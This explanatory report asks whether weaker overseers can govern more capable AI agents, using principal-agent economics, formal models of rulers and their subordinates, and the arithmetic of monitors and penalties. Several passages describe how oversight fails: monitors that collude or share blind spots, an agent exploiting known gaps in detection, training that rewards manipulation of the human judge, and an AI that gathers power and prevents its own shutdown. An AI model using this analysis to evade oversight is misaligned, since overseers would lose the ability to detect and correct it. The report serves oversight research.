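# Can institutions let weaker overseers govern more capable AI agents?

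## What it means for a weaker overseer to govern a stronger agent

Governing people more capable than oneself is an old problem in politics. A ruler is seldom the best soldier, spy or administrator in the state, and the palace guard could kill the ruler at any time, yet many rulers have stayed in power. People who use AI agents, meaning AI systems that plan and carry out tasks on someone's behalf, now face a similar problem. The agents work faster than their users and, in a growing number of fields, better. They still need an overseer, meaning a person, body or AI model that must check an agent's work and can stop or correct it.

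Chinese writers of the Warring States period, which ended in 221 BCE, treated this problem as normal in a monarchy. Han Fei, whom later scholars classed as a Legalist, observed that monarchs owe the throne to birth alone and so will usually be mediocre. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legalism in Chinese Philosophy* describes his remedy. Rival thinkers wanted the ruler to leave daily business to a worthy minister, but Han Fei thought every minister a potential usurper and proposed a procedure instead. The minister states what he will do, and the ruler assigns the task on that basis and later compares the result with the statement. The ruler rewards a match and punishes a mismatch, even when the minister has done more than he promised. A ruler can follow this procedure without knowing how to build a canal, because he only needs to know what the minister promised and whether it was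 built.

Two old objections to Han Fei's procedure are that it sometimes requires superhuman judgement from a ruler he assumed to be average, and that all the ruler's information comes from people who may be cheating. The sinologist A. C. Graham remarked that an elementary computer could perform every function of Han Fei's ruler, and wondered whether the ministers were really the ones ruling. A monarch can keep the throne for decades while officials run the country for their own benefit, so holding the position isn't enough to count as governing. In this report, an overseer governs an agent when the agent's conduct stays close to what the overseer wants and the overseer can still stop the agent.

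### The principal-agent problem

Economists study delegation as the principal-agent problem. A principal gives a task to an agent who has different aims and who knows or does things the principal cannot see. For example, before hiring a miner, an employer cannot tell whether an applicant is skilled (hidden information), and after the hire, the employer cannot see whether the miner works hard (hidden action). Neither would do any harm if the miner wanted exactly what the employer wants. *Contract Theory* (2016), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' explanation of that year's economics prize, makes the same point about car insurance, where the problem arises only if interests conflict and the insurer cannot fully observe the driver's conduct.

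*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) gives a numerical version of the mining case. A miner who digs hard finds $2,000 worth of gold with probability 2/3 and $500 worth otherwise. If the miner idles, the probability of the larger find falls to 1/3. On a fixed wage, the miner idles because digging hard is tiring and earns nothing extra, so the employer expects $1,000. If the employer instead pays $100 only after a $2,000 find, digging hard raises the miner's expected pay by $100 × (2/3 − 1/3), or about $33. The miner will dig hard if that more than compensates for the effort, in which case the employer's expected profit after paying the bonus rises to about $1,433.

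This solution works without the employer getting better at digging or at watching the miner, but it assumes that the employer can recognise gold, that the miner cares about money, and that the employer controls the money. How far these assumptions hold when the agent is much more capable than the principal is an open question that economists have rarely studied. In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Carlier and Davidson (2020) searched for models in which the principal reasons less well than the agent, consulted several contract theorists, and found only two papers. Most principal-agent models also assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent and that a court will enforce whatever contract they sign.

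The informational half of the principal-agent problem carries over to AI fairly directly. Rauba and colleagues describe systems in which one AI model splits a task among others and combines their answers without seeing the material each one worked from. Nobody can reliably predict a model's behaviour from its internal parameters, and the reasons it gives may be reconstructed after the fact. The half about motives fits less well. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, point out that the economic theory assumes an agent with its own interests, which the principal can bring into line through incentives. An AI agent may have acquired dispositions in training that depart from its instructions, and it is not obvious what could serve as an incentive. Carlier and Davidson suggest computing power, which would work only if the system had its own use for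 it.

### Detecting, deciding and enforcing

Governing an agent involves three jobs: detecting what it did, deciding whether that was acceptable and what should follow, and enforcing the decision. Ordinary institutions often give these jobs to different people. For example, an accountant finds the missing money, a judge who could not have found it rules on the case, and a bailiff with no accounting training collects the fine.

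Detecting, deciding and enforcing require different abilities. Detecting requires access to the evidence and enough skill to interpret it. Deciding requires a clear idea of one's own aims and some resistance to the agent's excuses, but often little technical skill if the evidence is in a form a layperson can follow. Enforcing requires control over something the agent needs, or the power to do something it cannot prevent. An overseer might control an official's salary, office or liberty, or an AI agent's permissions, its access to computers, or whether it runs at all. An overseer can meet all these requirements and still be worse than the agent at the work itself.

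A failure at any one job can be enough to lose control, though. Perfect detection is of little use to an overseer who cannot act on it. Carlier and Davidson note that an AI system that the police and the military could not constrain would have little reason to keep an agreement with people. They add that people would stop using AI agents once they found that they could not hold the agents to their terms, so enforcement probably works wherever people go on using them. That seems right for small, early failures, but much weaker for failures that appear only after people depend on the agents.

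The jobs also need not come in that order. Baum and colleagues adopt the engineer Thomas Sheridan's division of supervising an automated process into planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning from the result. They argue that AI agents strain monitoring the most. Their example is an AI secretary that handles dozens of messages an hour. If its owner must approve every reply, there is little point in having a secretary. If the owner looks only at overall patterns, they discover a breach of confidence only after the message has been sent. So Baum and colleagues would have the owner make many of the decisions in advance, by writing rules and the conditions under which the agent must stop and ask. The owner then inspects the record afterwards and revises the rules.

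### The kinds of capability gap

The capability gap is how far the agent exceeds the overseer in the abilities that matter for the task. An agent can be more capable in several ways, and different ways can make different parts of the overseer's job harder.

A gap in knowledge mostly makes it harder for the overseer to detect problems. Tallinn and Ngo's *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates* gives the example of chess and Go, where human experts already have trouble telling a machine's blunder from a brilliant move.

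An overseer who understands an agent's actions can still fail to govern it if the agent acts too fast. In the Flash Crash of 2010, trading algorithms that were simple by the standards of modern machine learning fell into a feedback loop and sent prices crashing within minutes. A regulator could have understood any one of those trades in a few hours, but any correction would have come after the crash. Some actions are also irreversible, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency off-switches and rollbacks may not work on agents that take them.

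Their numbers give AI agents a less clear advantage. A king has a handful of ministers, whereas a company can start another copy of an AI agent whenever it has the computing power. Each copy gives the overseer more conduct to inspect. But the overseer can copy software monitors just as easily (a monitor is a person, program or AI model that inspects an agent's behaviour and reports on it), and Carlier and Davidson expect competition among many AI agents to limit what any one of them can extract.

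A stronger agent can use persuasion to influence its overseer's decisions. Shen Buhai, another of the Legalists, warned that a minister can take a ruler's state without climbing the palace walls, by restricting what the ruler sees and hears. Tallinn and Ngo see a modern form of this in the way developers train AI systems. The people who reward a system's behaviour are part of the environment that it learns to influence. They can penalise the manipulation they notice, but the training still rewards the manipulation they miss. In one early experiment, a simulated robot learned to look successful to its human judge without doing the task.

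A palace guard is dangerous because he has physical power, which makes it harder for a weaker overseer to enforce its decisions. An AI agent that works only through software starts out with little physical power. Tallinn and Ngo doubt that this guarantees that people could switch it off, because a system that had already gathered economic or political power would have ways to stop them.

### Checkability

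How much a gap in knowledge matters depends heavily on the task. Checkability is how well an inspection distinguishes a violation from proper conduct. One simple measure is the probability that the inspection raises an alarm when there is a violation, minus the probability that it raises one when there is none. A score of 1 means the inspection is perfect, and a score of 0 means it provides no information.

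In the mine, the employer can inspect only the gold. If the employer treats a poor find as the alarm, the alarm goes off two times in three when the miner idles and one time in three when the miner digs honestly, so checkability is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. The smallest bonus that will get the miner to dig is the cost of the effort divided by checkability, so effort that costs $30 takes a bonus of $90. If luck mattered so much more that checkability fell to 1/30, a bonus could still get the miner to dig, but it would have to be $900, and hard digging would then bring in only $50 more on average.

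Tying rewards to measured results can do harm. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes a model by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom in which a job has several parts and the employer can measure only some of them. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores may neglect creativity and independent thinking, which are harder to measure. In such cases a fixed salary can work better. An overseer who rewards only what is easy to check runs the same risk with any agent, and a weaker overseer will presumably find fewer things easy to check.

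Some tasks are far easier to check than to do. Wei, in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, calls this the asymmetry of verification and gives sudoku as an example. Solving a puzzle may take a long search, but checking a solution only requires looking for repeated digits in each row, column and box. An overseer who is very bad at solving sudoku can still reject every wrong grid, because the standard is fixed, all the evidence is on the page, and each step of the check is simple.

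Other tasks lack these features. It may take years to learn whether an economic strategy was sound, and even then people will disagree about what would have happened otherwise. Checking work can even be harder than doing it. Anyone who has learned a little programming can write a program that eventually stops, yet Alan Turing proved that no general method can decide, for every program, whether it will stop. An inspector who may be facing a dishonest programmer has the harder job because he must be ready for any program, while an honest programmer needs to write only one that stops. The overseer can refuse any work that does not come in an easily checked form, but this means rejecting some good work.

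### Three substitutes for being stronger

An overseer who is less capable than the agent can look for a substitute for individual superiority. Three substitutes come up repeatedly, both in politics and in proposals for AI.

The most familiar arrangement is a coalition of monitors, none of which needs to be as capable as the agent. The overseer combines their reports, each weak evidence on its own, into one verdict. That verdict is unreliable if the monitors make the same mistakes on the same cases (correlated errors) or side with the agent (collusion).

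Institutional enforcement means that standing rules attach consequences to observed conduct, whoever is in charge. The penalty must follow the violation even when the agent is stronger than any official who applies the rule. There is some evidence that such rules affect AI agents too. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026) reports that agents under no such rules broke policy in 20.8% of runs when complying put them at the greatest disadvantage, and that agents under some sets of rules did so far less often.

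Layered delegation is a chain in which each level directs and checks the level below it. The capability gap between levels must be small enough for each to check the next, and faults must not pile up along the chain. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes a version for AI agents in which A delegates to B, B passes part of the task to C, and A checks how well B watches C rather than watching C directly. One of the later chapters of the *Book of Lord Shang*, a Legalist work, already identifies the weak point of such chains: a ruler appoints supervisors to stop officials from profiting at the state's expense, but the supervisors are after profit too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the chapter offers no solution to this problem. It goes on to recommend that the ruler rely on rules rather than intervene personally.

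AI models could serve as some of the monitors or intermediate levels in each of these arrangements. Multi-model oversight is any arrangement in which some AI models check the work of others on people's behalf.

### How the question reached AI

The economist Robin Hanson helped start the argument in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* by claiming that the fear of AI agents gradually taking control did not fit what economists know about agency failures, which are common but limited. Armstrong's reply, *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, moved the dispute from the agents to the institutions around them. It argued that human agents are limited because institutions and rivals restrain them, but that nobody can count on institutions to detect and punish abuses by powerful AI agents.

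Later writers proposed what those institutions might look like. Tallinn and Ngo wanted users to keep evaluating AI systems after release, and expected that people would eventually need AI systems to help supervise other AI systems because they could not keep up unaided. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, proposed that coalitions of AI systems restrain the strongest among them. Elsner (2025), in *The state as a model for AI control and alignment*, proposed drawing on the checks and balances of states. Among lawyers, Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on agents that make decisions people cannot interpret and operate at unprecedented speed and scale.

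By late 2026 the question has become practical. According to Rauba and colleagues, systems in which one AI model assigns work to others and assembles the results are already common, so models are supervising models whether or not anyone has worked out when that is safe. The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a central safeguard for high-risk systems, but Baum and colleagues argue that the usual conceptions of oversight assume identifiable moments when a person can step in, and agents that act continuously offer few of them. Commercial pressure also discourages close oversight, which, according to *Regulating AI Agents*, is costly and removes some of the autonomy people buy agents for.

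## Formal models of how rulers survive among capable subordinates

Political scientists and economists have built mathematical models of rulers who depend on people capable of overthrowing them. Some models deal with supporters the ruler needs, others with advisers who know more than the ruler or generals who command more force. In most of them the ruler has no special ability, so the ruler's survival in office has to depend on what the subordinates want, know and expect of one another.

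### Selectorate theory

The best-known model of supporters is selectorate theory, set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). It reduces a political system to the sizes of two groups. The selectorate, of size S, is everyone who could become one of the ruler's supporters, such as the voters in a democracy or the senior officers under a junta. The winning coalition, of size W, is the supporters the ruler must keep to stay in power.

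The ruler can spend revenue on public goods, which benefit everybody, or on private goods such as monopolies and bribes, which go only to supporters, and keeps whatever is left. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002), in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, give the example of a ruler with $1,000, which would buy a public good worth $20 to each person in the country. A ruler who needs 10 supporters can give each of them $100 instead, and they will prefer the money. Once the ruler needs more than 50 supporters, each one's share falls below $20, and they would rather have the public good.

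Loyalty becomes relevant when a challenger offers to spend the whole $1,000 on whoever helps him take over. The ruler cannot stop his supporters from accepting, but the offer is good only for the first year. Once in office, the challenger finds out which members of the selectorate suit him best and builds his lasting coalition from them. A defector cannot know beforehand whether he will be among them, so his chance of a lasting place is W/S. If S is 1,000, that chance is 1% when W is 10 and 50% when W is 500.

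The supporters' uncertainty saves the ruler a great deal of money. Suppose that supporters value next year's dollar at 90 cents today, and that the ruler hands out only private goods. The condition for loyalty that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues derive then simplifies to:

ruler's yearly bill = revenue × (1 − δ) / (1 − δ × W/S), where δ = 0.9.

With 10 supporters out of 1,000, the ruler pays about $101 a year to keep them loyal and keeps the other $899. Each supporter gets about $10 a year and turns down the challenger's $100, because it would come only once, with a 99% chance of nothing afterwards. With 500 supporters, the total would rise to $182, but the ruler would do better to buy the public good. Supporters then have no reason to be loyal, since a defector who loses his place still enjoys the public good, so the ruler has to spend the full $1,000 to match the challenger.

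A ruler can pay patient supporters less to keep their support, which reverses the usual finding that patience helps people cooperate to their own benefit. If the 10 supporters value a dollar next year at 99 cents today, the ruler can keep their support for about $10 a year in total.

The ruler's strength plays no part in this. Any one of the 10 supporters could end the reign by joining the challenger along with nine outsiders. They stay loyal because 990 other people could take their places.

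It is less clear whether real governments work this way. *The Logic of Political Survival* reported that countries with larger winning coalitions had better public services, even after controlling for democracy. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, showed that the statistical method had in effect left democracy out. It replaced each country's democracy score with the part of the score that coalition size could not predict, so anything the two had in common counted as an effect of coalition size. When Clarke and Stone used the real scores, 28 of the 70 published estimates lost statistical significance and another 5 reversed direction. The book's estimate that the largest coalitions added 13.5 years of life expectancy was more than four times the corrected figure.

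In reply, Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008), in *Retesting Selectorate Theory*, accepted the criticism of the method and ran new tests that did not use it. Coalition size had a significant effect in the predicted direction on 28 of 31 public and private goods. Gallagher and Hanson (2013), in *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory*, remained sceptical because the measures of W and S are crude and the theory assumes that everyone in the selectorate wants the same things. Several East Asian countries, later including China and Vietnam, grew fast for decades under narrow elites, although the theory predicts such growth only under broad coalitions. Who is in the coalition may matter at least as much as its size. In a later article, *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, Gallagher and Hanson concluded that the theory is a blunt instrument for understanding authoritarian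 rule. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *A new indicator of coalition size*, have since built a better measure of W. It generally outperformed eight standard indicators of regime type in accounting for 30 measures of government policy, including among non-democracies.

Most of this dispute is about public services, and the loyalty result has been tested much less. Clarke and Stone note that W and W/S have a correlation of 0.99 in the book's data, so those data cannot separate the effect of having few supporters from the effect of having replaceable ones. Kiflemariam and Knutsen (2026), in *Coalitions of Regime Supporters and Regime Survival*, review evidence from 1789 to 2020 that regimes with larger support coalitions last longer. Selectorate theory predicts that rulers with small coalitions last longest, but a regime can outlive many rulers, so both could be true. Regimes with larger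 coalitions had a lower risk of popular uprisings but not of coups, so coalition size did not seem to protect them from their own soldiers.

### Dictators and their viziers

In selectorate theory, the supporters are interchangeable and none of them is an expert. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin's *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011) models a ruler who needs someone who knows more than he does. This ruler faces a loyalty-competence trade-off, because the subordinates who would serve him best may also be the most likely to betray him.

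*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2023) uses a compact version of the model. When a rival challenges the ruler, the ruler is either safe or vulnerable, but he cannot tell which. He can pay for a strong defence, which always works, or do nothing, which is fatal if he is vulnerable. He asks his vizier before deciding. Every vizier notices real danger, but a less competent one also raises false alarms. A vizier who sees signs of danger can report them and collect his wage, or he can lie and tell the ruler he is safe. When he lies, the rival rewards him if the ruler falls, but a ruler who survives finds out and punishes him.

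An invented example shows the effect of the vizier's competence. The ruler is vulnerable in one challenge out of five, and the vizier values his wage at 10 and would lose 50 if punished. A fully informed vizier sees danger only when it is real. If he then lies, the ruler is certain to fall and nobody will be left to punish the vizier, so he will betray the ruler for any reward above 10.

If a vizier sees signs of danger half of the time even when the ruler is safe, the chance that the signs are real is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one in three. If he lies, he has a two-in-three chance of facing an angry ruler who is still on the throne. He will take that risk only for a reward above 130.

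The table adds a vizier who knows nothing and always raises the alarm. Its last two columns assume that rivals' offers average 50 and that small offers are more common than large ones (an exponential distribution).

| Vizier | Chance that an alarm is real | Reward needed to turn him | Challenges in which the ruler falls | Challenges in which the ruler pays for defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully informed | 100% | 10 | 16% | 4% |
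| Half informed | 33% | 130 | 1.5% | 56% |
| Uninformed | 20% | 250 | 0.1% | 99% |

The half-informed vizier is loyal because he can never be sure that a plot would work, though he is no more honest than a fully informed one. To secure that loyalty, the ruler spends a lot of money on defences he doesn't need.

Harsher punishment doesn't deter the fully informed vizier. If the ruler raises the punishment from 50 to 500, the half-informed vizier's price rises from 130 to 1,030, but the fully informed vizier's price stays at 10, because he betrays the ruler only when the ruler won't survive to punish him. A penalty that the next ruler would also impose could deter this vizier, which is one argument for institutional enforcement. A higher wage would also help if the vizier believes the ruler will keep paying it.

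Weak rulers have more reason to settle for a mediocre vizier. If the ruler is vulnerable in half of all challenges instead of a fifth, any alarm is more likely to be real, and the half-informed vizier's price drops from 130 to 40. Even the uninformed vizier will then change sides for anything over 70. False alarms also matter less to a ruler who is seldom safe, so he gives up less by hiring someone who raises many of them.

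In their 2023 paper, Egorov and Sonin add an explanation of how rulers become weak. A ruler who represses his opponents faces fewer challenges, but he has more to lose if he falls, because a successor will expect him to be dangerous and repress him too. He therefore cares more about loyalty, picks less competent advisers and makes worse decisions. Egorov and Sonin offer this as an explanation for Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, among other disasters. They acknowledge exceptions such as Francisco Franco, who brought in competent economic reformers late in his rule, and they cite four empirical studies that found the loyalty-competence trade-off in practice. They also remark that relying on someone's private knowledge amounts to sharing power with that person, as A. C. Graham suspected was the case with Han Fei's ministers.

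In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), one of the two economists called the original a "toy model", useful for showing roughly how things work but not for precise forecasts. The model leaves out, for example, any need for the vizier to be good at defending the state, an omission that matters more when the subordinate is a general.

### The guardianship dilemma

A guard strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to overthrow him. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma, and they usually conclude that a ruler is most at risk of a coup when an outside threat forces him to build up the army.

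McMahon and Slantchev (2015) argue in *The Guardianship Dilemma* that this conclusion overlooks the enemy a general must still face after seizing power. In their model, the ruler decides how large an army to give a general, the general decides whether to attempt a coup, and whoever is left then faces the enemy. Each side's chance of winning a fight is its strength divided by the combined strength of both sides, and competence multiplies strength.

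Suppose the ruler's own guards have a strength of 1 and the general's army has a strength of 4, so that a coup succeeds 80% of the time. Being ruler is worth 1 to the general, being a loyal general is worth 0.4, and being dead or in prison is worth nothing. Attempting a coup costs him 0.2 whatever happens. (These numbers are again only for illustration.)

If the enemy also has a strength of 1, the army will beat it 80% of the time. Loyalty is then worth 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 to the general, and a coup is worth 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.44, so he rebels. If the enemy has a strength of 8 instead, the army will win only one time in three. Loyalty is then worth about 0.13 and a coup about 0.07, so he stays loyal, because the throne is less attractive when he would probably lose it to the enemy.

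A ruler who knows how strong the enemy is can adjust the army's strength accordingly. He cuts it to 2 against the weak enemy, at which point the general prefers to stay loyal, and can safely raise it to 4 against the strong one. McMahon and Slantchev show that such a ruler can always keep the army loyal with some combination of benefits and limits, although he may have to accept a less effective army.

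The dilemma comes back when the general knows more about the enemy than the ruler does. If the ruler prepares for a strong enemy and the general learns that it is weak, the army of 4 will rebel. If the ruler prepares for a weak enemy and a strong one arrives, the army of 2 will stay loyal but win only one time in five. The dilemma weakens as the ruler's estimate of the enemy gets closer to the general's. So in this model, the ruler can manage a stronger general as long as the general doesn't know much more about the enemy.

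McMahon and Slantchev also dispute the idea that rulers should hire incompetent officers. Competence costs the ruler nothing and troops are expensive, so he does better to hire a good general and give him a smaller army. In the formula, a general who is twice as competent but has half the troops is just as powerful, and cheaper. They object that Egorov and Sonin's vizier model treats competence as unrelated to the ability to defeat the enemy, which is a fair criticism of it as an account of generals. But while a ruler can offset a subordinate's skill at fighting by giving him fewer soldiers, he has no equally simple way to offset a subordinate's better information. Both models find that better-informed subordinates are a danger to the ruler.

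Generals can also be disloyal by doing nothing. *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* argues that rulers fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime intact, and so have little reason to save the ruler from a popular uprising. A competent army will fight for him only if the rebels threaten everyone in the ruling elite, as a radical revolutionary movement might. This narrows the reassuring result considerably, because a grave threat makes the army loyal only when the army would suffer from it too.

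### When the agent can become the principal

In the standard principal-agent problem, an employee may shirk or steal but doesn't take over the company. Pantoja, Gehlbach and Luo (2025) point out in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of Autocracy* that organisational economists have always taken for granted who is the principal and who is the agent. That assumption isn't safe in a dictatorship, where a subordinate may replace the ruler.

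In *A Relational Theory of Autocracy*, Gehlbach, Luo and Pantoja let the agent attempt a coup himself, whereas Egorov and Sonin's vizier could only help an outside rival. If the coup succeeds, the agent becomes the ruler and must decide whom to trust in turn. A competent agent brings the ruler more income, but he is also better at coups and has more reason to attempt one. The ruler can keep him loyal by sharing the proceeds of power, but may decide that no available agent is worth that share.

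In *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, Gehlbach describes three patterns that the model produces, each named after a ruler. Idi Amin of Uganda had no regular right-hand man and often served as his own minister of defence. A ruler is likely to go without a deputy when he is too incompetent to be confident of winning a contest for power, or when power is so lucrative that any agent would want it for himself. Stalin chose Vyacheslav Molotov, who was able enough to be useful but not a rival of Trotsky's calibre. Kemal Atatürk was extremely capable, so he could risk having an extremely capable deputy, İsmet İnönü. Gehlbach regards partnerships like Atatürk's as the exception, since they require the right agent to come along at the right time.

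The three regimes illustrate the model but do not test it. The result is still discouraging for weak overseers, because a ruler's own competence determines how capable his subordinates can safely be. The rulers who most need capable subordinates are therefore the least able to employ them safely.

### Allies who can punish the ruler

Every arrangement described so far depends on subordinates believing that the ruler will keep paying them. He is tempted to stop, especially once he feels secure.

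The political scientist Milan Svolik studies this temptation in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012). In his account, a dictator shares power with allies who helped him into office, and keeps trying to take a larger share. The allies can threaten to remove him if he does, but they can't see everything he does. A minister's sudden death might be an accident or the start of a purge. The threat is credible only if the allies act on such signs, which means they will sometimes rebel against a ruler who has kept the bargain.

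Suppose that a ruler would gain 20 from a secret grab for power and lose 100 if he were removed from office. His allies rebel whenever they see alarming signs, which happens 60% of the time when he has made a grab and 10% of the time when he hasn't. A grab therefore raises the chance of rebellion by 50 percentage points. If half of rebellions succeed, it adds 0.5 × 0.5 × 100 = 25 to his expected losses, which outweighs the gain of 20 and deters him. The allies will still rebel against an innocent ruler 10% of the time. If he gets away with enough grabs that only a third of rebellions can succeed, the added expected loss falls to about 17 and no longer deters him. His allies are then effectively his employees, and Svolik calls him an established autocrat.

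Some institutions help by making the ruler easier to observe. Svolik and Carles Boix later argued that councils and ruling parties let allies meet regularly and clear up misunderstandings that would otherwise lead to rebellion, although this works only while the allies could still remove the ruler. McMahon and Slantchev doubt that imperfect observation explains many military coups, because generals can usually see the army's budget and the regulations that affect them. Their objection is less persuasive for conspiracies, which are harder to see than budgets.

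The economist Roger Myerson went further in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008), arguing that a ruler who is too free of control cannot recruit followers. A leader fighting for a throne needs supporters, and can pay most of them only after he wins. He then saves money by cheating any one of them, and loses nothing if the others don't hear about it or don't expect each other to react. Potential supporters can foresee this, so few will fight for him.

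Myerson's solution is for the leader to bring his supporters together in a court, where they can hear one another's complaints. If he cheats one courtier, the rest will stop trusting him and will not fight for him against the next rival, so he will lose his throne. This risk makes his promises believable, which lets him recruit a large force. A sensible leader would therefore, out of self-interest, set up a body that can bring him down.

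A shared history may also make power-sharing agreements more credible. Meng and Paine, in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, propose that regimes founded by rebels last unusually long because the leader had to delegate to his commanders during the war. After years of dealing with each other in this way, each side has reason to believe the other will honour such an agreement.

### Madison's divided powers

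In the models above, the arrangement serves the ruler. James Madison instead treated the citizens as the principals when he defended the proposed constitution of the United States in the *Federalist* papers of 1787–88. Citizens are numerous and scattered, and they know little of what officials do from day to day. Madison thought elections were the main control on government but not enough, and he had little faith in written limits on power, which he called "parchment barriers".

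Madison's solution, in *Federalist* No. 51, was to have officials restrain each other: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." The officials in each branch should have both the legal means and a personal motive to resist the other branches. A president, for instance, can veto bills, and loses some of his own importance if he lets Congress take over the executive's powers. Officials in one branch should depend as little as possible on the others for their appointment and pay, because the threat of losing a salary could stop them from resisting. Madison also wanted to divide the legislature, which he expected to be the strongest branch, into two houses with different ways of electing their members.

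Myerson's courtiers protect themselves and need to agree only that the ruler has cheated one of them, whereas Madison's officials protect citizens who may never learn that anything was wrong. The citizens can be less capable than any official, but they depend on the officials continuing to oppose one another. Political parties soon weakened this arrangement by giving the members of different branches a common interest. When one party controls both Congress and the presidency, a legislator may gain more from protecting the president than from defending the powers of Congress.

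### What the models require of subordinates

All these arrangements depend on subordinates wanting something that the ruler, or someone else in the system, can give or withhold. Supporters want money, viziers want wages and fear punishment, generals enjoy their position, and Madison's officials value their own authority. If the half-informed vizier in the earlier example cared about neither his wage nor his punishment, his price would drop from 130 to zero. He would be as easy to turn against the ruler as a fully informed vizier who was equally indifferent, so hiring less competent people would no longer protect the ruler.

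The subordinates also have to be rivals. Selectorate theory depends on each supporter caring whether he personally keeps his place. If ten supporters were content for any member of the selectorate to enjoy the private goods, they would have no reason to fear exclusion, and the ruler would lose his advantage over the challenger. Madison's officials likewise have to care more about their own branch's powers than about any project they share with the other branches.

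Finally, subordinates must find it hard to act together. If the 10 supporters in the selectorate example could jointly force a challenger to keep all of them, each one's chance of a lasting place would rise from 1% to 100%. By the same formula, the ruler's yearly bill would rise from $101 to the full $1,000. Yet Myerson's court works only because its members can act together against a ruler who cheats. Rivalry among courtiers may reconcile the two requirements, since they can punish a ruler just by withholding support but must agree on which of them will rule before they can replace him.

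## Formal models of monitors, penalties and chains of delegation

An overseer whose position is secure still has to detect violations, make them unprofitable, and delegate work down a hierarchy without losing control of it. Economists and political scientists have modelled all three problems, often using only simple arithmetic. The numbers in the examples below are illustrative, like those in the models of rulers.

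### Combining weak monitors

If ten monitors each have an independent 30% chance of catching an agent's violation, the probability that all ten miss it is 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8%. An overseer who acts whenever any of them raises an alarm will therefore catch about 97% of violations, compared with 30% using a single monitor.

The monitors do need to miss different violations, though. Suppose 40% of violations are undetectable to every monitor, and each monitor catches half of the rest. Each one still catches 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% overall, so an overseer who tested them one at a time would notice no difference. But ten of them together now catch just under 60%, and adding more monitors can't raise the total above 60%.

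Extra monitors also raise more false alarms. The last column of the table assumes that each monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions, independently of the others.

| Monitors | Violations caught, independent errors | Violations caught, shared blind spot | Harmless actions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 1% |
| 3 | 66% | 53% | 3% |
| 10 | 97% | 60% | 9.6% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 60% | 63% |

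Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of which are violations. Ten independent monitors will catch nine or ten of the violations but also flag about 955 harmless actions, so only about one alarm in a hundred is real. This is a serious problem for an overseer who finds it hard to judge the flagged cases. Responding only when at least two monitors flag the same action catches 85% of violations and flags only 0.4% of harmless actions, so about one alarm in six is real.

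The best-known result about combining judgements is the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. If each juror is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, the probability that the majority is right rises towards 100% as the jury grows. With jurors who are right 60% of the time, a jury of 11 is right about 75% of the time and a jury of 101 about 98%. If each juror is wrong more than half the time, a larger jury does worse.

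A majority vote among the ten monitors would catch less than 5% of violations, because six or more of them rarely notice the same one. The overseer does better by not counting silence as a vote for innocence. A monitor then only needs a checkability above zero, so that its alarms carry some information, and doesn't have to be right more than half of the time. With a hundred independent monitors of this kind, an overseer who acts when ten or more raise an alarm will catch practically every violation and almost never accuse an innocent agent.

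The independence assumption is much harder to drop, because the overseer has nothing to combine if no monitor reports anything. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns that dependence on a few underlying AI models could make many systems fail together.

Correlated errors do less harm when the overseer only wants to compare agents. A strict inspector who marks every worker down by two points still ranks them correctly. Baldenius, Melumad and Ziv, in *Monitoring in Multiagent Organizations*, found that when one monitor's errors tend to go in the same direction, the overseer should divide that monitor's attention among several agents. Comparing agents does not help if they are all breaking the same rule and the monitor cannot see it.

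### How likely detection must be

An overseer doesn't have to catch every violation if the prospect of a penalty keeps the agent from trying. Let g be the agent's gain from a violation that succeeds, F its loss if the overseer catches it, and p the chance of detection. A violation is then worth (1 − p) × g − p × F to the agent on average. The agent has no reason to attempt it if this is zero or less, which means that

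p ≥ g / (g + F).

If the gain from a violation is 100 and the penalty is 50, the overseer must catch at least two-thirds of violations, which would take four independent monitors that each catch 30%. If the penalty is 400, catching one-fifth is enough, and the overseer would need only one monitor.

A larger penalty can therefore make up for poor detection, which is useful to a weak overseer. Monitors that share the blind spot can't reach the two-thirds detection rate that a penalty of 50 requires, however many are used, but one is enough when the penalty is 400. This holds only if the agent cannot tell which violations fall into the blind spot. If it can, it knows it won't be caught for those violations, and no penalty will deter it from committing them.

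Penalties also stop working when the gain is very large. With a penalty of 400, deterring a violation worth 10,000 requires detecting it 96% of the time, and deterring one worth a million requires 99.96%. If the overseer cannot impose any penalty, F is zero and detection must be certain. A coup combines both problems, because the gain is enormous and, as with the fully informed vizier, success removes the person who would have punished the attempt.

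Detection also has to lead to punishment. If the overseer punishes only half of the violations it detects, and the agent keeps its gains from the rest, the required detection rate in the 400 case doubles from 20% to 40%. Punishing innocent agents weakens deterrence too. If ten monitors cause the overseer to punish an honest agent 9.6% of the time, the agent loses 38 on average by being honest, and the required detection rate rises from 20% to about 28%.

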